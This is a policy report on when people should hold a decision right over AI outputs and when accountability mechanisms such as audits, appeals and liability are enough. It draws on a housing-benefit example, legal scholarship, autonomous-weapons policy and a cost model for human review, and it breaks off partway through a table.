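# Human control over AI decisions: when to require a human decision and when to rely on accountability

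## Two ways for people to control AI decisions

Human control over AI decisions means the arrangements by which people determine, check or answer for what an AI system does. Most take one of two forms. A person can hold a decision right, which is the authority to make, approve, veto or reverse a particular decision. Or people can rely on an accountability mechanism, which requires someone to explain the system's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Laws, agencies and companies use both, often for the same system. The mix affects how many mistakes go undetected, how much the checking costs and who answers when something goes wrong.

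In an invented but ordinary case, a public agency pays housing benefit, and an AI system reads each application, looks up the applicant's income, and grants an amount or refuses. People could have power over this system at seven points. Officials write the rules the system has to apply, such as how to count irregular earnings. A senior manager decides whether the agency may use the system at all. A caseworker may have to approve each decision before the agency pays the claim or sends a refusal. A duty officer may monitor the claims and halt the system if refusals suddenly double. Auditors may rework a few hundred old claims by hand each quarter. A tribunal hears applicants who think the agency decided wrongly. A court may order the agency, or the firm that sold it the system, to compensate someone who lost a flat because of a wrong refusal.

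The agency could staff all seven points or only a couple. Breaking a decision into its parts first makes the options easier to compare.

### The steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decisions into four steps: initiation (proposing a course of action), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how well the decision makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). In the benefits case, the AI system initiates the decision by proposing an award, the caseworker ratifies it by approving the award, the AI system then implements it by triggering the payment, and the auditors do the monitoring.

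Fama and Jensen argued that large corporations, partnerships and nonprofits can survive even though their decision-makers bear little of the financial result, because they separate "decision management" (proposing decisions and carrying them out) from "decision control" (ratifying and monitoring them). Nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. Small firms often don't separate the two, because only the one or two people who made a decision tend to know enough to check it. Instead, these firms make those people the owners, so they pay for their own mistakes.

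Their theory covers private organisations built on voluntary contracts, and it concerns people whose interests conflict, so it applies to a benefits system only by analogy. The analogy is decent because an AI system bears none of the loss from a bad decision and the agency can't fix that by making it an owner, so the available remedy is separate control. But separate control doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Fama and Jensen observe that in a partnership with many partners, it is inefficient for every partner to help ratify and monitor everything. They also stress that the knowledge relevant to a decision can be hard to pass from one person to another. A caseworker who must approve claims has to acquire enough of that knowledge to form an opinion on each one.

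Their scheme groups ratification and monitoring under one heading. With AI systems, much of the practical disagreement is about how to divide effort between the two. A decision right usually means a power to ratify, though it can be wider or narrower. For example, one caseworker may be able to rewrite an award, while another may only be able to block it.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007), a study of European public bodies, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to a ruined public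 image. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of decent and open behaviour that people often give the word, and it is more useful here because one can check whether an arrangement meets it.

Several practices that are called accountability fail this test. If the benefits agency posts its monthly error rate on a website, Bovens counts that as transparency but not accountability, because no specific forum has to scrutinise the figures. If a committee can question the agency but the answers can't lead to consequences, the agency is only supplying information. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone itself, however. An ombudsman usually can't enforce a recommendation, but parliament can pressure the minister, who can pressure the head of the agency.

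Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, and his conditions suggest that an AI system can't be the actor, at least for now. A language model can give reasons for refusing a claim, but it has no obligation to give them to anyone, and they may not be what produced the output. The bigger obstacle is that an AI system has no savings, post or career to lose. Officials often change course because they expect a bad judgement, and Bovens treats this as part of how accountability works. Engineers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, which may well fix the fault, but that repairs the system rather than holding it to account, and people have to decide to do it.

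Bovens accepts organisations as actors even though they aren't human. Unlike AI systems, organisations have assets that a court can reach and officers who must appear and speak for them. A legislature might someday create something similar for AI systems. Until then, the agency, the supplier or a named official answers to the forum, which can use the system's logs and generated explanations as evidence.

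It is often unclear which of these should answer. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders can't tell who contributed what. In the benefits case, a ministry wrote the rules, a supplier trained the model, a manager set the threshold for refusal and a caseworker clicked "approve". A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at its head, or each individual in proportion to what they did. It could also hold any member responsible for everything, but Bovens thinks this is rarely fair. The caseworker is the easiest to find, but not necessarily the most at fault. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame while a possibly faulty system stays in use.

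### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, like a caseworker who has to approve every claim. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene, like a duty officer who sees payments going out and can stop them. With the human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene while the system runs. For example, an agency might process claims overnight, and the first person to look at one might be an auditor or a tribunal judge months later. Even then people have some control, since they wrote the rules and approved the system. Chiodo and colleagues also record the term "human in command" for people who determine how the system works at this higher level.

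The simplest way to tell whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop is to ask, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) ask designers in *Humanwashing*, whether the machine needs a positive instruction to act or acts unless someone halts it. For example, when a caseworker is away from her desk, claims pile up unpaid if she is in the loop, but all go through unchecked if she is on it.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop in engineering carries instructions back to the machine. A supplier can therefore advertise a "human in the loop" when that person only receives reports and has no power over the outcome. The complaint is fair, but the terms are probably too common to abandon. A claim that uses them is of little use unless it specifies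 what the person sees, when they see it and what they can change.

Chiodo and colleagues make the last of these precise. They model the system as an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that at certain steps sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output. If the program never sends a real question, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". If it sends exactly one and returns the answer as its result, the person performs an "endpoint action". If it can send more than one, there is "involved interaction".

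Three caseworkers with the job title "reviewer" could fall into different classes. One can only accept or reject the computed award. Another chooses between several assessments prepared by the system. A third corrects the income figure, asks for a missing payslip and has the system recalculate, perhaps several times. Chiodo and colleagues favour the third arrangement for safety because the person has more chances to notice a problem before the result is final, though they accept that it makes the outcome harder to predict. Their label "trivial" understates the importance of the first caseworker's role, at least in this setting, because an applicant whose award is stopped has no money for rent, while a driver who stops a route planner can still go another way.

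Engineers still use a ten-step scale of automation that makes finer distinctions than the loop does. It grew out of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on steering underwater vehicles remotely. At level one, the person does everything. At level four, the computer suggests an action, such as an award, which the caseworker is free to ignore. At level five, it acts if she approves. At level six, it acts unless she vetoes in time, so the award goes out at midnight if she hasn't blocked it. At level seven, it pays the award and then tells her, and at level ten, it acts without regard to her. The line between being in the loop and on the loop falls between levels five and six.

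*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that one system can have several levels of automation at once. It distinguished four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The benefits system might fetch tax records and compute entitlement with no human involvement, then wait for a caseworker to choose. She holds the decision right, but if the system fetched the wrong person's tax record, she is relying on that error when she approves and may have no independent way to detect it.

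Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", which describes the duty officer's night shift well.

### Timing and unit

Decision rights and accountability mechanisms differ mostly in timing and scope. People usually exercise a decision right before a decision takes effect and use accountability mechanisms afterwards. Approval normally covers one case, while an audit covers the whole system. The seven points in the benefits case don't all follow this pattern.

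| Point of control | When people use it | What it reaches | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Before any claim | Whole system | Decision right over the design |
| Approving the system's use | Before any claim | Whole system | Decision right over deployment |
| Approving each claim | Before the claim takes effect | One claim | Decision right |
| Watching and halting | While the system runs | One claim or the whole system | Veto over a claim, or shutdown authority |
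| Auditing a sample | Afterwards | Whole system | Accountability |
| Hearing appeals | Afterwards | One claim | Both |
| Paying for harm | Afterwards | One applicant or many | Accountability |

Appeals count as both because the tribunal can reverse the refusal and can also make the agency justify it. Shutdown authority, the power and technical means to halt a running system, is harder to classify. Bovens treats accountability as one kind of control among others, and a duty officer who shuts a system down without asking anyone for an explanation is exercising another kind. In practice, though, shutdown authority belongs with the accountability mechanisms, because people use it in response to conduct they have already observed, and a forum can order a shutdown as a consequence.

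Timing doesn't perfectly separate the two kinds of control either. Bovens notes that a forum's powers can include a veto, and that parliamentary committees sometimes make ministers defend their position before a meeting in Brussels.

A hypothetical example shows why the unit matters. Suppose the agency handles 10,000 claims a week, the AI system gets 3% of them wrong, and a careful check takes ten minutes. Checking every claim takes about 1,670 hours a week, or roughly 45 full-time caseworkers, and gives them a chance to catch all 300 errors before anyone is harmed. Auditing 400 random claims takes about 67 hours. The auditors should find around 12 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within a couple of percentage points, but the other 288 or so stand unless the applicants appeal. If nine of those 12 errors involve self-employed people whose income the system misreads, correcting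 the system once protects every later applicant in that position. Caseworkers checking every claim might each see only a few of these errors and fix them for months without noticing the pattern.

The agency can combine the two. It might require a caseworker to approve each refusal, let the system grant applications automatically, and audit both. It can also hold caseworkers to account for their approvals, so that they have a reason to read the file. But once a caseworker has signed off on every refusal, the supplier and the manager who set the threshold can each blame the caseworker who signed, and the forum again faces the problem of many hands.

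The choice between these forms of control for a given system depends on what each prevents and what its drawbacks are. Approval in advance can stop a wrong refusal from reaching the applicant if the caseworker spots it, but it adds time to every claim, including the 97% that were right. Accountability takes less work per claim and can fix the system itself, but it lets the first errors through. Back pay may make up for a refusal that a tribunal overturns within a fortnight, but it does much less for a family whose landlord has already evicted them. Some people also want a human decision for reasons other than catching errors. The right choice for a system that handles forty claims a day and makes mistakes any caseworker can see may be wrong for one that takes thousands of actions an hour and makes mistakes its reviewers can't recognise.

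## Deciding what the human decision is for

Lawmakers who require a human decision seldom state what it should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that without a stated aim, nobody can tell whether adding a person helped. In the benefits case, an agency that makes a caseworker approve every refusal might want the caseworker to catch wrong refusals, explain refusals, treat applicants with respect, answer for the outcome, or keep refusals from going out faster than anyone can deal with the consequences. The caseworker needs different powers for different aims, and some aims don't require the power to decide.

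Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in an automated process. The five that matter most here correspond to the agency's possible aims. Of the other four, the first is to take over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. This person needs the authority to shut the system down and the skill to carry on, but doesn't have to approve anything beforehand. An interface worker, such as a tax adviser who types a client's details into a program, may have no influence on the result. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job. Professions often present this aim as error correction, which hides the option of correcting errors with better software. A "stand-in" is there so that officials can show they did something. If an agency can find no other reason for its reviewers, it should probably spend the money elsewhere.

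### What each purpose requires

The most obvious purpose of a human decision is to correct errors, and an accountability mechanism is often enough for that. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If a claimant didn't reply, MIDAS charged them with fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds, without any official taking part. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, and after a class action the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

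That remedy was natural but may not have been the best. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% of the findings were wrong even when a reviewer took part. The cases with and without a reviewer may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates doesn't cleanly measure the reviewers' effect. An audit could have exposed the problem almost immediately. If 93% of findings are wrong, someone who reworks 20 of them should expect to find 18 or 19 errors, enough to justify halting the system. Michigan eventually reversed about 44,000 cases.

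Audits help much less when errors are scattered and irreversible. Approval in advance is then the main way to protect the people in the first batch of decisions, provided that reviewers catch the errors. Audits are better than case-by-case approval at revealing bias, because a police officer who rejects one false match won't learn from it that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men.

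A person who gives reasons has to understand how the system reached its result but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. A duty to explain is therefore enough, and Bovens already treats that duty as part of accountability. The explanation has to be genuine, though, and a caseworker who can't see why the system refused a claim can only make up a justification afterwards. There is some evidence that people care who decides. In a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But whether the data came from a third party or was collected for that decision mattered far more. An agency worried about legitimacy might do more to improve it by no longer buying data from third parties than by hiring reviewers.

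A human decision is harder to replace when its purpose is to protect dignity. In the strong version of the argument, deciding something important about people from their records alone treats them as objects, so another person must make the judgment. In the weak version, people need a chance to describe their circumstances, understand the outcome and contest it, and a human decision matters only as a means to these things. An agency could provide them in other ways, such as an interview before the decision or a hearing afterwards. Even the strong version supports requiring a human decision only if the person really considers the case, because a caseworker who clicks "approve" after four seconds shows applicants little respect.

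If the aim is to have someone bear responsibility, the reviewer is often the wrong choice. Crootof and colleagues think holding her responsible can be fair if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise she is in Elish's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she had little control over. American judges regularly assign liability for robot accidents to the person in the loop rather than to the people who designed or bought the machine. An organisation that wants someone to answer for its system should look for the person who actually has all four, who may well be a manager.

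Slowing a process down is useful when speed itself does the damage. Regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each order, but a delay doesn't need a person. The American stock exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of fibre, and the benefits agency could cap daily refusals at a number its phone lines can handle. Human approval adds something to a plain delay only if the aim is for each use of the system to require somebody's time and thought.

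### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European law already contains something close to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a computed risk score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender may safely stay in the community. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) concludes that no principle justifies such a right in general.

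He limits the question to governments that use machine learning to distribute benefits or coercion, in areas where they make many similar decisions and have plenty of past data. People choose the training data and the goal of every such system, so humans are always involved in a sense. He argues that the right to a human decision is therefore meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the system has classified someone. He tests four justifications for this right: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society at large.

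Huq argues that machine-learning tools often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than people at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments in which using a model instead of judges could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He takes seriously the concern that a system's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group, but he considers this a problem of equality that returning decisions to more error-prone people wouldn't solve.

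Huq finds the interests of the person affected harder to assess. People may want to take part in a decision even when doing so doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that this supports a right to a human decision, and he questions whether a human decision is more dignified than a machine's. A welfare applicant who goes before an official may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and she might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. Some people want a human to decide because they hope for mercy, which nobody has a right to.

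People also know things about themselves that a system doesn't. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling, but he argues that it can't settle whether human review helps overall, because reviewers who correct errors for some applicants may introduce errors for others. His main example is American federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is no known correct sentence to compare against and a disparity isn't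 necessarily an error. Huq also doubts that individual appeals would help, and he worries that correcting cases one at a time delays fixing the system that produced them.

Two complaints about machine decisions concern the state's reasoning. The first is that the decisions come without reasons, and the second is that they rest on statistics about other people. Huq replies to the first that governments often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a machine decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied earlier when they chose its data and goal.

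Huq's answer on statistics uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, assumes that it is blue now, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have changed if the screen had been another colour. If a court convicts on statistical evidence like the owner's, its verdict would be the same whatever the defendant did, so the threat of conviction gives people no reason to behave well. Huq accepts that this counts against using statistics to establish who did what in the past. He replies that most government systems make predictions, and that deterrence is an interest of the state, not a right the defendant can claim.

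Finally, a right to a human decision might benefit society by restraining the state, countering automation bias, limiting the power of large organisations, or letting the law develop case by case. Huq thinks there are better tools for most of these aims, such as frequent audits against automation bias. He also doubts that scattered individuals could use a personal right to do much about concentrated power. But he allows that a human decision may be worth having in particular places for these reasons.

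Huq still wants limits on machine decisions, but he bases them on what the technology can do. He thinks governments shouldn't use a system where they lack enough past data, where they can't measure the outcome they care about (he mentions software that scores teachers), or where the decision involves ethical judgment. Everywhere else, people should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a risk score calibrated if, say, 30% of the people with a 30% score go on to reoffend. He requires that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet common industry standards of performance, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that the details need more work. Industry standards in particular are a weak requirement if the whole industry performs badly.

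In this report's terms, Huq would replace a decision right with accountability mechanisms, mainly testing, audits and lawsuits over the system as a whole. His argument works fairly well against a universal right, which is all he sets out to refute. It is less useful for a particular system because he considers each justification separately. A reviewer who catches a few errors, explains the outcome and slows the process a little might be worth her salary, even though none of these benefits would justify it alone.

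Since 2020, language models have also become able to read a letter from someone like Taylor and ask her for the missing document, so hearing people out no longer always requires a person. But they will also answer moral questions when asked, so governments can't rely on technical limits to keep machines from making moral decisions and have to set the limits themselves.

### When the machine does better

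Cary Coglianese, an administrative lawyer, supports the comparative part of Huq's case. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that agencies already run on algorithms, namely human brains and bureaucratic procedures. These are prone to fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, and they are not transparent either. An agency should therefore compare a proposed system with the officials it would replace rather than with a perfect decision-maker. Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case whether to automate, checking that the conditions for machine learning exist and that it would demonstrably improve on current practice.

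In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), Orly Lobel goes further and argues that a right to a human decision needs a matching right to an automated one, along with duties to use AI where it does better. Laws that address only the harms of AI overlook the people whom tired officials misjudge. Huq's example of Flint, Michigan, fits her argument. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. It went back to human decisions and found such pipes far less often.

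Flint is about as strong a case for a duty to automate as one could find. A prediction about a pipe puts no one's dignity at stake, and a crew that digs the pipe up learns straight away whether the prediction was right. The case is much harder to make for bail. Courts never observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so any claim that a model beats judges rests partly on assumptions. A duty to automate seems reasonable where someone has compared the model with people on the same cases, weighed the severity of the errors as well as their number, and found that a human decision serves no other purpose. Without that comparison, the duty would rest on the supplier's claims.

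### Judging a person

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends a human role on grounds of individual justice, which he describes as the demand to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Even an accurate machine-learning system can't meet this demand, because it works by generalising. If a designer gives it more facts about an applicant, it will still treat her as it learned to treat people with similar facts.

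People generalise too. A caseworker who believes a story about a lost payslip draws on other applicants she has met. But she can sometimes notice that a feature nobody planned for changes the case. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example of such "situational correction". A program may calculate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the estimate doesn't apply. Binns accepts that individual justice competes with other kinds, such as consistency, and discretion used for one applicant can easily look like favouritism to the next.

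Individual justice requires a decision right, because someone must be able to depart from the standard result, but a person need not decide every case. An agency could send only unusual claims to a caseworker. The system may not recognise which claims are unusual, though, so any applicant should also be able to ask for a caseworker.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi criticise the "Awful Human Argument", the claim that machines should take over because people decide so badly. They object to the comparison because they think machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, favour what can be quantified, and often keep human biases. They think this matters most in decisions about people, which can call for moral and emotional judgment.

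Huq, like his critics, excludes ethical decisions from automation, so they disagree mostly about how many decisions have a moral part. Calculating a housing award from payslips involves almost no moral judgment once someone has written the rules. But some housing laws also require the agency to decide whether applicants made themselves homeless deliberately. To apply that test to a woman who left a violent partner or a man who gambled away his rent, someone has to decide what it was reasonable to expect of them. No later event will show whether the answer was right, so the agency can't learn much from an error rate. A person should make that judgment, but the system can still calculate the award.

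### A responsible person before the harm

Another argument for requiring a human decision is that somebody must be responsible before anything goes wrong. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know and control what it would do. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004).

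A court can close part of this gap after the harm by making the operator pay compensation whether or not it was at fault. But compensation doesn't identify a wrongdoer, and people who have lost a relative often want more than money. The prospect of paying it also does less to make people careful in advance than having to put their name on a document.

Requiring a person to decide each case may only put that person in the moral crumple zone. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a better test, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and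 recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Human review of each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. Suppose a caseworker approves 400 refusals a day and has never learned where the system goes wrong. Nobody can trace a wrongful refusal to her in the required sense, because she didn't understand what she was approving. Suppose instead that a senior manager has studied the error rates, knows that the system misreads self-employed income, excludes those claims and accepts responsibility for the system's decisions on the rest. A wrongful refusal among those can be traced to her, even though she never sees the applications.

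So the demand for a responsible person usually supports giving someone the right to decide on deployment and having a forum that can hold that person to account. Part of Matthias's problem remains, because the manager's understanding goes out of date if the system changes after she signs. She must either be able to freeze the system or study it again when it changes. If nobody understands the system well enough to sign, that is a reason not to deploy it, and adding a reviewer who understands even less won't help.

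### Lethal force and nuclear launch

Many governments and writers want a person to decide whether to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. They often call this "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Official texts tend to be vaguer about what the person must do.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander might therefore exercise the judgment by choosing the area, the time and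 the type of target, and then let the weapon find the targets itself. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, which gives them the right to decide whether a weapon is deployed.

American policy is shifting towards looser control. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. It also raises the possibility of fully autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which leaves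 the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical.

The directive may be about to change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reports that in June the president told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum from the start of that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive seems to have appeared in the press by early October. The 2023 wording probably still stands, though the unannounced change in April is a reason for caution.

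On 30 September the defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The definition of autonomous weapons is also in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the department should update its definitions rather than replace them.

International talks haven't settled the matter either. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of government experts has a mandate to draft elements of an instrument before the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Its working draft calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, which leaves about as much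 open as the American wording. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there was still none in early October of that year. Large majorities in the General Assembly have backed work towards one, though the United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the existing rules as "contested and incomplete".

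A moral disagreement underlies the diplomacy. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in a 2013 report that machines without morality or mortality shouldn't have power over human life and death. On this view, a machine that kills someone wrongs that person even if the target was lawful, because nobody considered whether this human being should die. The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that robots could in time follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. If he is right, insisting on human decisions would lead to more civilian deaths.

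Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, but he acknowledges in the title that soldiers make terrible mistakes. He opens with his Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, and people in that condition set a low standard for a machine to beat.

The dignity argument is hard to reconcile with weapons that armies already use. An artillery shell can't consider its victims either, and the gunner may never see them. Heyns's supporters can answer that the gunner at least chose to fire at that place. But then the argument requires only that a person judge a particular attack, which a commander can do without approving each target. A human decision doesn't always satisfy dignity, either. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed a hijacked plane to be shot down in certain circumstances. An official would have made the decision,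 but the court still found the law incompatible with human dignity because it treated the people aboard as objects. So dignity can outweigh the number of lives at stake, but it may rule out the killing itself, whoever decides on it.

An autonomous system that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if it leads commanders to order more strikes. Suppose soldiers kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes and an autonomous system kills eight. If the system makes strikes so cheap and easy that commanders order 150 instead of 100, it kills twelve. Huq suggests, similarly, that if a human role reduced the use of lethal drones without seriously harming the war effort, there might be an obligation to keep it. That role would serve the friction purpose, which doesn't depend on the person being more accurate than the system. Claims about accuracy are also hard to check in war,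 where the enemy changes tactics to deceive the system, and a flaw in one model can recur in every drone that uses it.

The case for a human decision is therefore strongest for weapons that select people as targets, where dignity, friction and responsibility all favour one. It is weak for missile defences. As Crootof and colleagues note, an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision, and waiting for one could kill the people below. Attacks on vehicles or buildings that may have people inside fall in between. For these, it may be enough for a commander to set tight limits on place, time and target, but only if she has good grounds for predicting what the weapon will do within them.

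Nuclear launch is an easier case. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was political, with no means of verification, and it didn't cover the warning systems that inform the decision. Still, requiring human control follows even from Huq's restrictive criteria, because there is no record of past nuclear exchanges from which a system could learn when to launch, and the choice is clearly a moral one. The requirement also takes very little staff time, since the decision almost never arises.

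In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. One good guess doesn't prove that officers are reliable, but it shows the kind of reasoning that designers may fail to build into an automated system. The main objection to requiring a human decision is that the delay could let an enemy destroy a country's weapons before it responds. Governments can deal with that risk in better ways than automating the decision, for example by keeping submarines that can survive a first strike.

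### From purpose to form of control

Anyone choosing or judging a form of control can work through three steps.

1. Write down the purpose as a result that someone could check. "At most one refusal in a hundred is wrong" will do, but "human oversight" won't. If there are several purposes, list them separately.
2. For each purpose, find the weakest control that achieves it, meaning the one that leaves most of the work to the system. Start with audits and liability after the event, then consider explanations and appeals on request, monitoring with shutdown authority, approval of selected decisions, and finally approval of every decision.
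3. Give the people involved the powers that the purpose requires. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains it must be able to see how the system reached it.

The benefits agency might want human involvement for five reasons, three of which don't require a caseworker to decide claims. An audit can find systematic errors, such as misreading self-employed applicants' income. An officer with access to the system's workings can explain refusals to people who ask. A senior manager can take responsibility by signing off on the system before it goes live. Caseworkers do need to decide claims where a wrong refusal would lead to eviction before an appeal, or where someone must judge whether the applicant became homeless deliberately. If those claims make up 5% of the weekly 10,000, caseworkers have 500 to decide. At ten minutes each, that takes about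 83 hours a week, compared with 1,670 for checking every claim, although judging why someone lost their home will probably take longer.

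## Estimating whether reviewing each decision is worth its cost

An office can put an approximate price on catching errors more easily than on the other purposes of review. A reviewer prevents some harm by correcting the AI system's errors, causes some harm by changing correct outputs, and costs money either way. With rough figures for all three, an office can estimate before hiring reviewers whether checking every decision would do more good than harm.

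*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The criterion multiplies the harm or benefit of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. To apply it, the designer needs to supply how often failures occur, how often the person and the machine each miss real failures and raise false alarms, and how much harm or benefit follows from wrong and right decisions.

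They compared a person with a machine. An office considering review has to compare the AI system alone with the same system plus a reviewer, so the test changes slightly:

> Net value per decision = (AI error rate × catch rate × harm of an error) − (share of correct outputs × false override rate × harm of a wrong override) − cost of review

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If the result is positive, reviewing every decision is worth its cost on average. If it is negative, the office would do better to accept the AI's decisions without review, at least in terms of errors.

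### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose the benefits agency's system gets 2% of claims wrong, and each wrong decision does $5,000 of harm on average. Caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, but they also wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions. Each of these mistaken changes does $2,000 of harm. Each review costs $10.

The reviewers save the agency 0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000, or $60 a claim, by catching errors. Their wrong overrides cost it 0.98 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $39.20 a claim. After paying $10 for each review, the agency gains $10.80 a claim, or $108,000 a week on 10,000 claims.

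That margin is thin, because review breaks even at a catch rate of 49.2%, when the errors caught are worth the $49.20 that overrides and staff time cost. Caseworkers who caught 45% of the errors would correct 90 wrong decisions a week, but their review would still cost more than it was worth.

Review in this example also raises the number of wrong decisions per 10,000 claims from 200 to 276, because the caseworkers correct 120 of the system's errors but add 196 of their own. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right about those cases more often than the system is. The agency's caseworkers are right less often, so their reviews are worth the cost only because a wrong override does less harm than an AI error. If a wrong override did $2,600 of harm instead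 of $2,000, the gain from review would disappear.

Now suppose the supplier improves the system so that it gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, and the agency then uses it for decisions where an error does ten times the harm.

| AI error rate | Harm per error | Value of errors caught | Harm from wrong overrides | Cost of review | Net value per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
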